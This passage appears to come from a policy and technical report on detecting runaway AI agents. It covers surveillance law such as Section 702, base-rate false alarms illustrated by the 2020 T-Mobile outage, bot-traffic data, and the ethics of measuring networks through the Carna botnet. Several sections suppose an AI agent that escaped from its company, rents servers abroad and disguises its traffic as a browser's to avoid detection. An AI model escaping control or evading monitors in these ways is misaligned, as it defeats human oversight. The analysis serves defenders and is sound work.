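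| All NSA foreign collection | 1.6% of the internet's daily traffic | An NSA statement of August 2013 |

Metadata records who communicated with whom and when. Agencies could keep it longer than the content of messages because it takes up much less space. An analyst who heard of an attack a month later might therefore find the metadata but not the messages.

Even 1.6% of internet traffic is a lot of data. The NSA put the total at 1,826 petabytes a day, so its share would be about 29 petabytes. The agency said it selected 0.025% of that share for review, or 0.00004% of the world's traffic, but multiplying the two percentages gives 0.0004%, ten times as much. Because video makes up a large part of internet traffic, the NSA's share of people's messages could have been much higher than its share of the data.

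All of these figures are more than a decade old, and encryption now hides much more of the content that passes through a cable.

### Section 702 after its expiry

The NSA does much of its collection abroad under presidential orders. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government compel American companies to help. It works in three steps:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of information they want and set rules for choosing targets and searching the results. A special court reviews these for up to a year at a time.
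2. The NSA or FBI chooses a target, who must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad, and enters a phone number or email address that the target uses.
3. The government orders a provider to hand over the target's communications. It can also demand access to the internet's main cables, as Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, explain.

The court approves the rules but not each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). ODNI stresses that the law doesn't permit bulk collection, because analysts must justify every target. In 2024 Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026),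 a civil liberties advocate, told Congress that the extension covers a "dizzying range" of organisations.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until their own expiry dates. The court reportedly approved the latest orders in March, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that they last until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

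In early December, Congress still hadn't agreed on a renewal. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Without a renewal, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had only 606 targets under such orders.

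Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the court controls these searches. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an unpublished ruling criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging this filtering as searches. If so, the official search counts are too low.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 openly permits bulk interception. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can issue a warrant covering all the traffic on a cable if the main aim is to obtain communications sent or received by people abroad. Analysts may then search the results for approved purposes, though they need further authorisation to pick out the messages of somebody in Britain. The government argued in 2016 that bulk powers had been essential in identifying 95% of the cyberattacks its agencies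 had discovered over six months, a figure that excludes attacks they missed. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's previous system had violated privacy rights, partly because it lacked independent authorisation, but the court didn't rule out bulk interception itself.

### The gap inside the United States

The attackers who hid malware in SolarWinds updates exploited the limits on American surveillance. NPR's *After a major hack, U.S. looks to fix a cyber ‘blind spot’* (2021) reports that they rented a server from GoDaddy, an American hosting company. Someone checking an infected computer would have seen it communicating with another machine in the United States, which didn't look particularly suspicious. The NSA generally can't follow such traffic inside the country. It can alert the FBI, which may seek a court's permission and contact the victim, but this can take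 days, and by then the intruder may have left.

General Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, called this a "blind spot" in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021). "We can't see all of the dots," he said. He also blamed legal barriers and disincentives that kept companies from sharing information with the government. In 2022 Congress ordered rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents.

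Senator Ron Wyden argued that the government could improve its defences without warrantless monitoring of the domestic internet. The way the attack was discovered partly supports his argument. The intruders had been in victims' networks since about March 2020, and FireEye found them in December because an employee noticed an unfamiliar phone logging in with a colleague's credentials. A cable tap might have recorded the attackers' connections, but an analyst would still have needed a reason to pick them out.

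Section 702 narrows the gap a little. It lets the government demand the data of a foreigner abroad who rents an American server, but the government has to know which account to ask for.

### Looking for an unknown kind of actor

An AI agent with no known operator would be hard to target under this system. The topics the US court has approved for Section 702 include foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drugs. An agent run by a foreign government could fall under the first topic. But if an agent had escaped from an American company and was renting servers in several countries, an analyst would have no foreign person or group to name as the target.

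Bulk systems are more flexible. According to XKeyscore's training slides, analysts who had no name or address to start from could search for anomalies, such as people using encryption or a language unusual for their region. The same approach might find an agent, but only if somebody thought to look for one and knew what its traffic looked like.

### How secrets reach the public

Governments often publish technical warnings jointly. In May 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued one about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that was breaking into American infrastructure. It listed commands and files that defenders could search for. A follow-up in February 2024 revealed that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

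A government can also declassify a conclusion and keep the records behind it secret. In February 2022, the White House blamed Russian military intelligence for DDoS attacks on Ukrainian banks only three days after they happened. It said known Russian infrastructure had sent large volumes of traffic to Ukraine, but it didn't publish the traffic data. Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, gave the public even less to check after a series of outages in the United States in November 2026. Anews' *US intelligence director says recent service outages not state-sponsored attack* (2026) reports that he told a House committee the outages were unrelated and had come from maintenance and technical changes. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted a separate team of intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion.

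Victims may hear about an intrusion privately long before the public does. NSA reports normally hide the names of Americans, including companies, but other agencies can request them. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities this way, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. The agencies probably needed many of those names to warn the organisations concerned. But a private warning can easily fail. When an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to say Russian hackers were in its network, the technician who took the call wasn't sure the agent was genuine.

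Allies share much more with one another. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that the Netherlands' intelligence services had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and warned the Americans about an attack on the State Department. The receiving ally usually can't publish such a warning without permission from the service that supplied it, because the source belongs to that service.

### Would states share data about a runaway AI agent?

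The argument that they would share it is that an agent copying itself across borders could damage any country's hospitals, banks or power stations, and no government could be confident of stopping it alone. WannaCry is a partial precedent. The NSA had kept secret the Windows flaw that WannaCry used, but told Microsoft about it after learning that somebody had stolen its code. Once others could use the flaw, the NSA had much less to gain from secrecy and much more from a patch.

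The same case also supports the opposite argument, because the NSA kept quiet as long as it thought it alone had the advantage. A government that discovered a runaway agent in a rival's network might prefer to study it, copy the exploits it was using or let the rival suffer. If the agent came from one of its own companies, the government might hope to contain it before anyone found out. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout, although the radiation threatened its own citizens as well as its neighbours.

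In the early stages, a government may also be unable to tell a runaway agent from a rival's operation, and would probably treat the evidence like any other intelligence about that rival. Releasing the addresses the agent uses and the flaws it exploits would carry less risk, especially if ordinary companies can observe them too. Governments are therefore more likely to share those details than evidence of where the agent came from, particularly if they collected that evidence inside another country's network.

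## The T-Mobile outage of 2020: false alarms and rare events

On 15 June 2020, a fibre link failed, and faults in T-Mobile's own network turned that failure into a nationwide outage. Customers across the United States couldn't make calls or send texts, and a false rumour spread online that the country was under a huge DDoS attack. The main evidence for an attack was a public map that looks alarming every day.

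### What the attack map showed

Digital Attack Map draws DDoS traffic as lines on a world map. Jigsaw, a division of Google, made the site with data from the security firm Arbor Networks. During the outage, a Twitter account that claimed to speak for the hacking group Anonymous posted a screenshot of the map to its 6.5 million followers and suggested that China might be responsible. CyberScoop's *No, that wasn’t a DDoS attack, just a cellular outage* counted more than 17,000 retweets of two such messages. Some news sites repeated the claim, and Security Affairs' *T-Mobile suffered a major outage in the US* (2020) stated that the map had confirmed a massive attack.

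Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, seemed to support the story because it also showed problems at Verizon, AT&T and Sprint. The Forbes article *T-Mobile, Fortnite, Instagram, Comcast, And Chase Bank Have All Experienced Outages* (Damiani, 2020) reported that some people believed the failures were part of a coordinated attack.

Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, was among the first to object. In a tweet quoted by Republic World (2020), he called the map "a random sample of global DDoS traffic badly plotted on a world map". VICE's *T-Mobile Outage Causes Unfounded Panic About a DDoS Attack That Didn’t Happen* pointed out that, according to the site's own FAQ page, its data was incomplete and might misidentify attacks. The article also mistakenly reported that an information-sharing centre linked to the US Department of Homeland Security had called the outage a DDoS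 attack. According to the alert quoted by CyberScoop, the centre had received no reputable information about such an attack.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had better data than the map, and he gave three reasons to reject the story in a thread reproduced by 9to5Mac. People using WARP, a Cloudflare app that carries a device's traffic through the company's network, were reaching the supposedly affected services with no more errors than usual. Traffic at the major internet exchanges hadn't jumped, as it would have during such a disruptive attack. None of the other large operators his staff knew had noticed anything odd.

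Prince also explained why many genuine complaints on Downdetector were about the wrong company. T-Mobile customers were complaining that they couldn't reach popular services, and the site then listed those services as offline. Customers of other phone companies had trouble too, but only when they called T-Mobile numbers. AT&T later estimated that over 99.9% of its customers' calls to T-Mobile failed between 2 pm and 6 pm.

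The *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a series of faults. A fibre link in the south-east failed at 12:33 pm. T-Mobile had misconfigured its routes, so the diverted traffic went to a router that couldn't pass it on, and the Atlanta area lost its connection for 12 minutes. Phones there tried to register with the network again, but a software error kept sending each request to the same unreachable machine. The repeated attempts overloaded the registration system. Engineers blamed the link and shut it down, which recreated the original fault. They needed an hour to restore it because their remote tools depended on the path they had disabled. By about 3 pm registrations were failing nationwide.

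T-Mobile restored service at 12:46 a.m. the next day. The FCC estimates that at least 41% of all calls failed, including 23,621 to the emergency number 911. T-Mobile's own customers' phones had flooded its systems, much as ordinary resolvers had added to the flood at Dyn in 2016.

### One hostile session in a million

An alarming map is evidence of a national attack only if it is more likely to appear during such an attack than on an ordinary day. Digital Attack Map looked alarming on both. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. If H means that a session (one visit or connection) is hostile and A means that a detector raises an alarm about it, then

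P(H|A) = P(A|H)·P(H) / [P(A|H)·P(H) + P(A|not H)·P(not H)]

P(H) is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are hostile. P(A|H) is the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches, and P(A|not H) is its false-positive rate, the share of innocent sessions that it flags. P(H|A) is the chance that an alarm is real, which is what the person reading it wants to know.

Suppose one session in a million is hostile, and the detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Then

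P(H|A) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00099

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A network with ten million sessions a day would have about ten hostile ones, and its staff would have to find them among some 10,000 false alarms.

| Change to the detector | Hostile sessions caught | Innocent sessions flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 |
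| Catches every hostile session | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flags a tenth as many innocent sessions | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 101 |
| Flags a thousandth as many | 99% | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Needs a second, independent signal that is equally good | 98% | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Needs a second signal that also flags 10% of the first one's false alarms | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | 102 |

Catching more of the attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, a thousandfold reduction here. As with IODA's outage alarms, a second signal achieves this easily if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Prince's three checks were useful for this reason. The screenshot of the map and the complaints on Downdetector were also two signals, but neither distinguished an attack from a failure at one phone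 company.

### Why unusual traffic is mostly harmless

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that produced a million log entries a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If a detector caught both and flagged one in every 100,000 innocent events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in every 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

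People stop paying attention to alarms long before that point. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

He then compared his target with published tests of detectors. Some detectors looked for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks, and the best of these came close to one false alarm per 100,000 events. But in the largest test, their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had no signature for. Anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag anything else, are meant to catch new attacks, but the ones he could assess had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

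Axelsson's scenario is harsh in that it gives the detector only one chance to notice each intrusion. He concedes that someone using a stolen account might leave traces in many more entries. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps would also give a detector many chances, if someone could link the steps.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection on networks works much less well than machine learning does elsewhere. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, such as another spam email. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything unfamiliar as suspect. This works badly on networks because innocent traffic is too varied for the examples to cover nearly all of it. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs all change enormously within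 hours, and badly written software constantly produces packets that nobody would have predicted. Most of what is new on a network is therefore harmless. Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between finding that a connection is unusual and knowing whether it is an attack, which is what the operator needs.

### AI agents among the other bots

Looking for automated behaviour would hardly narrow the search for an AI agent that acts without permission. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that programs produced 53% of the internet traffic the security company Thales observed in 2025. If the same share of sessions is automated, and every hostile session is automated, then learning that a session is automated raises the chance that it is hostile from one in a million to 1.9 in a million.

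Thales classed 40% of all traffic as "bad bots", which guess passwords, scan for weaknesses or copy data in bulk. These bots create a base-rate problem for an observer looking for a rogue AI agent, because an ordinary script that guesses passwords may look very similar. A website owner who wants to block all bad bots doesn't have this problem, because they are so common.

Thales's daily count of blocked AI-driven requests rose from two million to 25 million during 2025. The count covers only AI programs that identified themselves or that Thales could detect, so part of the rise might come from more programs identifying themselves, which attackers who run their own models have no reason to do.

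The names programs give are unreliable in both directions. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes two cases recorded by Cequence, another security company, in the autumn of 2026. In one, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in a single October week under the name of a popular AI agent. All were failed sign-in attempts by attackers trying stolen passwords. That week, Cequence counted about two-thirds as many genuine visits from AI agents across five industries. One attack on one site produced this imbalance, so it is weak evidence of the usual ratio, but anyone who counted agents by name that week could have got a badly wrong answer.

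A longer Cequence dataset, from May to November, shows the same kind of imitation on a smaller scale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of visits made under the name of Perplexity's agents were probes for passwords, keys and similar secrets. Cequence stressed that any bot can use the name and that the figure isn't evidence against Perplexity.

The other case involved a real agent that looked like a person. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal AI agent, a telecom company began receiving a new stream of visits that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks the traffic had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed the extra security checks, read bills and put phones in shopping baskets.

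A browser update exposed this group of visitors. The company's human customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but the share of this group using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all of its machines together. The timing is an independent signal because it doesn't depend on what the visitors did on the site. But it identifies a group rather than a single visitor, and it works only after somebody has separated the group from the rest of the traffic. Cequence judged the visits automated but harmless, and they were allowed to continue.

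Thales and Cequence sell protection against bots, and their figures come from their own customers and classifiers. Outsiders can't check how many human visitors the companies counted as bots, or how many bots they counted as human.

### Quiet traffic and the label "AI-assisted"

In *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026) compared 96 million packets from 2021 with 96 million from 2025, all recorded by Merit's network telescope. They simulated an alarm set to go off when traffic rose well above its 2021 level, and report that 97.47% of the 2025 traffic stayed below the threshold. When they made the alarm more sensitive, its false-positive rate rose to 68.10%. They conclude that modern bots, some assisted by AI, space out their packets to avoid detection.

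The data doesn't support the claim about AI. Carbajal and colleagues label the whole 2025 sample "bot traffic" and the whole 2021 sample "baseline", although a telescope received mostly automated traffic in both years. They measured the packets' timing, source addresses, countries and target ports, none of which distinguishes an AI agent from a script.

The evidence for deliberate evasion is also weak. They set the threshold at the 2021 average plus three standard deviations, or 57,102 packets a second. That is 30% above the 2025 average of 43,900, so most of the traffic would have stayed below it whether or not anyone was trying to hide. They also point to a cluster of 1 to 100 millisecond gaps between consecutive packets. If they measured those gaps across the telescope's combined traffic, each gap depends on when different senders transmitted, so it can't show that any one program was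 pausing. At the 2025 average rate, little more than 2% of such gaps could last a millisecond or longer.

Their most useful result is that the share of packets aimed at ports used by industrial equipment rose from 0.82% to 1.51%. Even this result warrants some caution, because each year's sample consists of 48 short recordings totaling about 40 minutes, and a few large scans could have shifted the share.

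### Ways to change the arithmetic

A detector that looks for one very specific mark can have an extremely low false-positive rate. An ordinary packet had a one in 2^32 chance of carrying Mirai's fingerprint by accident. At the same base rate of one in a million, and with 99% of hostile sessions carrying the mark, the detector would raise more than 4,000 true alarms for every false one. However, it would miss any hostile program that didn't carry the mark.

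No known feature appears in the traffic of every AI agent. Help Net Security reports that some legitimate agents now sign their requests cryptographically, so a website can recognise them and reject impostors that can't produce the signature. These signatures don't help identify an agent that disguises its traffic as a browser's.

Decoys such as honeypots change the base rate instead. Nobody has a legitimate reason to visit one, so a much larger share of its visitors are hostile. If the share is one in ten, the detector from the example above produces 110 true alarms for every false one. This helps only if the aim is to find hostile visitors in general. Honeypots set up to count AI agents still have to distinguish them from many ordinary scripts, and if one visitor in a million is an agent, the detector again produces about a thousand false alarms for each true one.

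Defenders can also change how they respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting may let more evidence accumulate, but it also gives a real intruder more time.

Automated triage, in which software investigates each alarm before a person sees it, makes a large number of false alarms manageable. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 95% of the true ones, staff would read about 11 false alarms for each real attack, down from 1,010. Language models can do some of this work by reading the logs around an alarm, as a human analyst would. The improvement will be smaller if the triage software relies on the same clues as the detector, because it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

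People triaging alerts can also dismiss a real warning, especially when a company is assessing an alert about its own AI agents. OpenAI made such an assessment in 2026 and judged the alert harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that defenders should study false positives as closely as true ones. That would take time, but it could help them find real attacks that someone had wrongly dismissed.

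## The Carna botnet of 2012: legal and ethical limits on measurement

In 2012 an anonymous researcher broke into about 420,000 routers, set-top boxes and similar devices and used them to scan every IPv4 address. The researcher named this botnet Carna and announced the results on 17 March 2013, along with nine terabytes of logs (King and Dainotti, 2013, *Carna botnet scans confirmed*). Anyone could download the data, and other researchers disagreed about whether to use it.

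### How the census worked

According to the researcher's own account, *Internet Census 2012*, the project grew out of a joke about trying "root" as both username and password on random addresses. A small sample suggested that at least 100,000 devices would let a stranger in. Spread over the 3.6 billion addresses the researcher meant to scan, that is one device in every 36,000. A program testing ten addresses a second would find the next one in

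36,000 / 10 = 3,600 seconds = 1 hour

If each captured device joined the search and the total doubled every hour, it would reach 100,000 in about 16.5 hours. Code Red had grown on the same principle.

The researcher tried to avoid doing damage. The program ran at the lowest priority, left passwords unchanged and disappeared when the device restarted. It ignored the traffic passing through each router, and it stayed off rarer types of device that might control industrial equipment. A text file on each device explained the project and gave a contact address. But when a criminal botnet called Aidra began taking over the same devices, the researcher closed Telnet on them until the next restart to keep Aidra out.

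The scans found 420 million addresses that answered a ping more than once and another 36 million with an open port. A further 141 million appeared to be behind firewalls, and 729 million had a domain name but showed no other sign of use. The number of addresses in use was therefore between about 450 million and 1.3 billion, depending on what counts as use. Some of the data was wrong because certain providers' equipment intercepted the probes and answered for machines that didn't exist.

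### Whether to use the data

King and Dainotti confirmed that the scans had happened. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) report in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* that CAIDA looked only at the probes aimed at its own telescope, to avoid harming anyone. Malécot and Inoue took the same approach, then realised that their telescope had recorded the addresses of Carna's devices, which amounted to a list of machines with weak passwords. They kept the list confidential while they looked for an acceptable way to deal with it.

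Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann (2014), in *An Internet census taken by an illegal botnet*, found many technical faults in the data. According to Thomas and colleagues, the three concluded that the scan had been unethical because it contributed nothing technically new, though they had used its data to reach that conclusion. Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter (2014), in *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset*, were concerned that researchers who use data they could not lawfully have collected may encourage other people to break the law for them.

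Others were more willing to use the data. Parth Shukla of the Australian response team AusCERT wrote to the anonymous researcher and received additional data. Shukla told eWEEK that, according to the researcher, nobody else had asked. The data was already public, and refusing to read it would not have undone the break-ins.

Necessity is a better test than publicity here, and Carna mostly fails it because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, researchers could have run their own scans legally and got more reliable results. In August 2013 a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free program that could scan one port across IPv4 from a single computer in under 45 minutes. Carna's data is still of some use for comparisons with the internet of 2012. The project's warning about default passwords had little effect, since Mirai used them to enter devices four years later.

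### The four principles

In August 2012, while Carna was running, the US Department of Homeland Security published *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which gives ethical guidance for research on computers and networks. *The Menlo Report* takes three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

Respect for persons means that people should be free to decide whether to take part in research. A review board may waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. *The Menlo Report* notes that it can be impossible to inform the owners of machines in a botnet. That exception covers researchers who study somebody else's botnet, whereas Carna's creator had infected the machines. Few owners would ever find a text file inside their router.

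Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and increase benefit. The precautions count in Carna's favour, but nobody could have tested the program in every home and office where it ran. If it had broken something, the researcher might never have found out. The early trial on about 30,000 devices had already exposed the password problem, so most of the later intrusions only made the census bigger. Closing Telnet kept Aidra out but could also have locked out an owner or provider who used Telnet to manage the device.

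Under the principle of justice, researchers shouldn't choose people merely for convenience. Carna's creator chose devices because they were easy to enter. Their owners bore the risk and got no lasting protection, since a device was as open as before once it restarted.

Under the fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the law, publish their methods and take responsibility for their actions. Carna's creator described the methods in detail and withheld the bot's code to prevent abuse, but avoided accountability by staying anonymous. Thomas and colleagues accept that illegal research can occasionally be ethical if the researchers are open about it and face the consequences. Dittrich and colleagues say that no academic review board would have approved Carna.

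### What the law allows

States intercept communications under separate laws, such as Section 702. For everyone else, the rules depend on the activity.

| Activity | United States | European Union | What researchers rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting content | The Wiretap Act forbids it, with exceptions | National laws protect confidentiality under the ePrivacy Directive | Consent, or a provider's right to protect its network |
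| Collecting metadata | The Pen Register Act restricts recording it in transit | ePrivacy rules bind providers; the data protection regulation (GDPR) covers personal data | Agreements with providers; GDPR's research rules |
| Scanning | No specific ban | No specific ban; GDPR may cover the results | Mostly custom |
| Running a sinkhole or honeypot | Usually lawful, because the operator is a party to the communication | GDPR covers the addresses recorded | Public interest or a legitimate interest in security |
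| Entering a machine to clean it | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access | National computer-crime laws forbid it | The owner's permission |

The Wiretap Act has no exemption for research. A university's network staff may inspect packets to stop an intrusion, but a researcher who wants the same packets for a study needs another legal basis, such as the consent of one party or, in some states, of every party. Leaving a network unencrypted doesn't give others permission to record its traffic. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to exempt Google from the Act for recording data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks with its Street View cars.

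American law is less strict about metadata once a provider has stored it. The provider may generally give it to a private researcher but not to a government body without legal process, and a state university may count as one. Thomas and colleagues cite legal advice to collect only the necessary data, from the smallest possible network, and to avoid storing full packets.

A sinkhole's operator can usually record what infected machines send, because the machines send it to the operator's own server. That data may include stolen passwords, which the operator then has to protect. An intruder can use a honeypot to attack someone else unless its operator restricts outgoing traffic. Researchers who write to a suspected AI agent also have to consider that a person may be reading their messages.

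In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court compared access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to a gate that is either up or down. A scanner that requests a server's public page bypasses no access control. Logging in with a default password is much harder to defend, even though such passwords offer little protection. A Rapid7 researcher told SecurityWeek that Carna's method was "highly illegal in most countries". Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutors. Belgium and Portugal have passed laws that give limited protection to people who look for security flaws.

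### When an IP address is personal data

The German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal websites storing their visitors' IP addresses. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a changing address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor that are reasonably likely to be used. In Germany, an operator could ask the authorities to obtain the visitor's name from the internet provider after an attack. The court also held that keeping a website working could justify storing addresses without consent.

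The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The court confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. The agency could link the comments to their writers, but the consultancy might have had no reasonable way to identify them. The agency still had to tell the writers that the consultancy would receive their data.

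A sinkhole operator who sends IP addresses to internet providers to help them identify customers would struggle to call those addresses anonymous. Böck, Fejrskov and colleagues (2022) argue that tracking botnets counts as processing personal data, and that the legal basis differs between public-interest research, commercial tracking and tracking by internet providers. GDPR allows scientists to reuse data for research that others collected for another purpose, with safeguards such as replacing names or addresses with codes.

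Those codes must be hard to reverse. If a researcher replaces each IPv4 address with an ordinary hash, someone else can hash all 2^32 addresses and look for matches to recover the originals. A graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so this takes about four seconds. Hashing with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

### Cleaning other people's machines

In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an IP address that a version of the PlugX spying program used for its command server. Tens of thousands of infected machines contacted the address every day, and Sekoia found that it could send them a command to delete the malware. Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to send the command because it had no legal right to change machines in other countries.

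The FBI then obtained warrants and used the method to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025. Since 2016, US court rules have allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches in botnet cases that span five or more judicial districts. The FBI had already used warrants in 2021 to delete back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without first telling the owners.

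Many owners never cleaned Conficker off their machines, which is a good argument for such operations. But a deletion command that works in a laboratory may crash an old hospital computer, and it can destroy evidence of what the intruder took. It also doesn't necessarily fix the original flaw. The FBI, for example, left patching the Exchange servers to their owners. Carna's creator was never accountable for such risks, whereas a warrant makes somebody accountable for them within one country, though it gives no authority over machines abroad.

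### Customs for scanning

Researchers who scan the internet have developed their own rules, which the ZMap team helped set out in 2013. Under these rules, researchers should scan from addresses whose domain names and web page explain the project, offer an easy way to opt out, and scan no more often than necessary. Over about 200 scans, the team received exclusion requests covering about 0.1% of public IPv4 addresses.

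Scanning in random order keeps the load on each network low. A 45-minute scan sends a block of 256 addresses about one packet every ten seconds, and a scan spread over a day sends one every five or six minutes. Carna's probes came from 420,000 strangers' devices. Recipients couldn't tell who was responsible or ask to be left out, and might have blamed a device's owner.

Researchers can sometimes find compromised machines without entering them. Many servers let people log in with a cryptographic key, and some respond differently to a public key that is already installed. Researchers identified over 21,700 compromised systems by presenting the public halves of keys that attackers are known to install. They couldn't have logged in because they didn't have the private halves. They sent warnings through Shadowserver and a national response team.

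### Harm to volunteers

Measuring censorship often means requesting forbidden websites, and in a repressive state the police may question the person whose connection was used. OONI's volunteers choose to run its tests, and the app warns them of the risk, but they can't know how their government will treat them a year later.

Encore, a 2015 project, had website owners add code that made visitors' browsers try to load material from possibly censored sites, without asking the visitors. *Ethical Considerations for Web-based Censorship Measurement* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) places such methods in a wider debate that includes Carna. Encore's developers limited their tests to popular sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which browsers often contact anyway. The conference that published the work attached a note about the ethical concerns. Asking for consent would have produced fewer measurements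 and might have alerted the authorities, but it would have let the people at risk decide whether to take part. Censored Planet lowers the risk by testing through organisations' servers, although the servers' owners haven't agreed either.

### The same records can find agents and dissidents

Anyone who can search a database for customers who contacted a command server can also find those who contacted a banned newspaper by changing the address in the query. A search for hidden AI agents would probably be more intrusive, because nobody has a list of their servers. Investigators would have to look for clues such as traffic through unfamiliar relays and long encrypted sessions, which people avoiding censorship also produce.

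Civil-liberties advocates object to mass collection even when the first user of the data has good intentions. A later government can demand the records, and people who know they are being watched may avoid lawful contacts and searches. False alarms also put innocent people under suspicion.

The security case starts with the spying that criminals and foreign states already do through infected machines. Companies and intelligence agencies also hold much of the data, so keeping it from independent researchers doesn't end the surveillance. In *Ten Things Lawyers Should Know About Internet Research*, claffy argues that privacy rules have left scientific knowledge of the internet weak because researchers seldom get data from working networks. These points strongly support controlled access to existing records, but they are a much weaker argument for collecting new ones.

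One technical compromise that can reduce the conflict is to publish only totals with random noise added, a method called differential privacy. For a simple count in which each machine adds at most one, the noise typically has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. A botnet of 100,000 machines would still stand out, but the noise would hide a single AI agent, because the method is designed to hide whether any one machine is in the data.

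Another compromise is to delete records quickly. The SolarWinds intruders were in victims' networks for about nine months before FireEye found them, so an operator that kept records for only 30 days would have lost most of the evidence. Operators can keep less detailed records for longer, and *Traffic Monitoring Considered Reasonable* recommends giving each researcher only the detail a particular question requires. But nobody knows in advance which details will matter for an unfamiliar kind of intruder.

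A third method, private set intersection, lets an investigator check a list of suspicious addresses against an operator's records and learn only the matches. One version works like this:

1. The investigator turns each address x into a number H(x), raises it to a secret power a, and sends the results to the operator.
2. The operator raises those numbers to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends H(y)^b for every address y in its records, in random order.
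3. The investigator raises the second set to the power a. An address on both lists gives the same number, H(x)^(ab), in both sets.

Nobody can feasibly reverse the calculations to recover the addresses. The operator doesn't learn what is on the investigator's list, and the investigator doesn't see the rest of the operator's records. But this also means the operator can't tell whether the list contains command servers or newspapers. A court or an independent body could approve each list and limit its length, to stop an investigator from submitting every address on the internet. Even then, the method finds only addresses that somebody already suspects, so it would miss a new agent's relay.

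## AI-run intrusions seen through decoys and exposed servers

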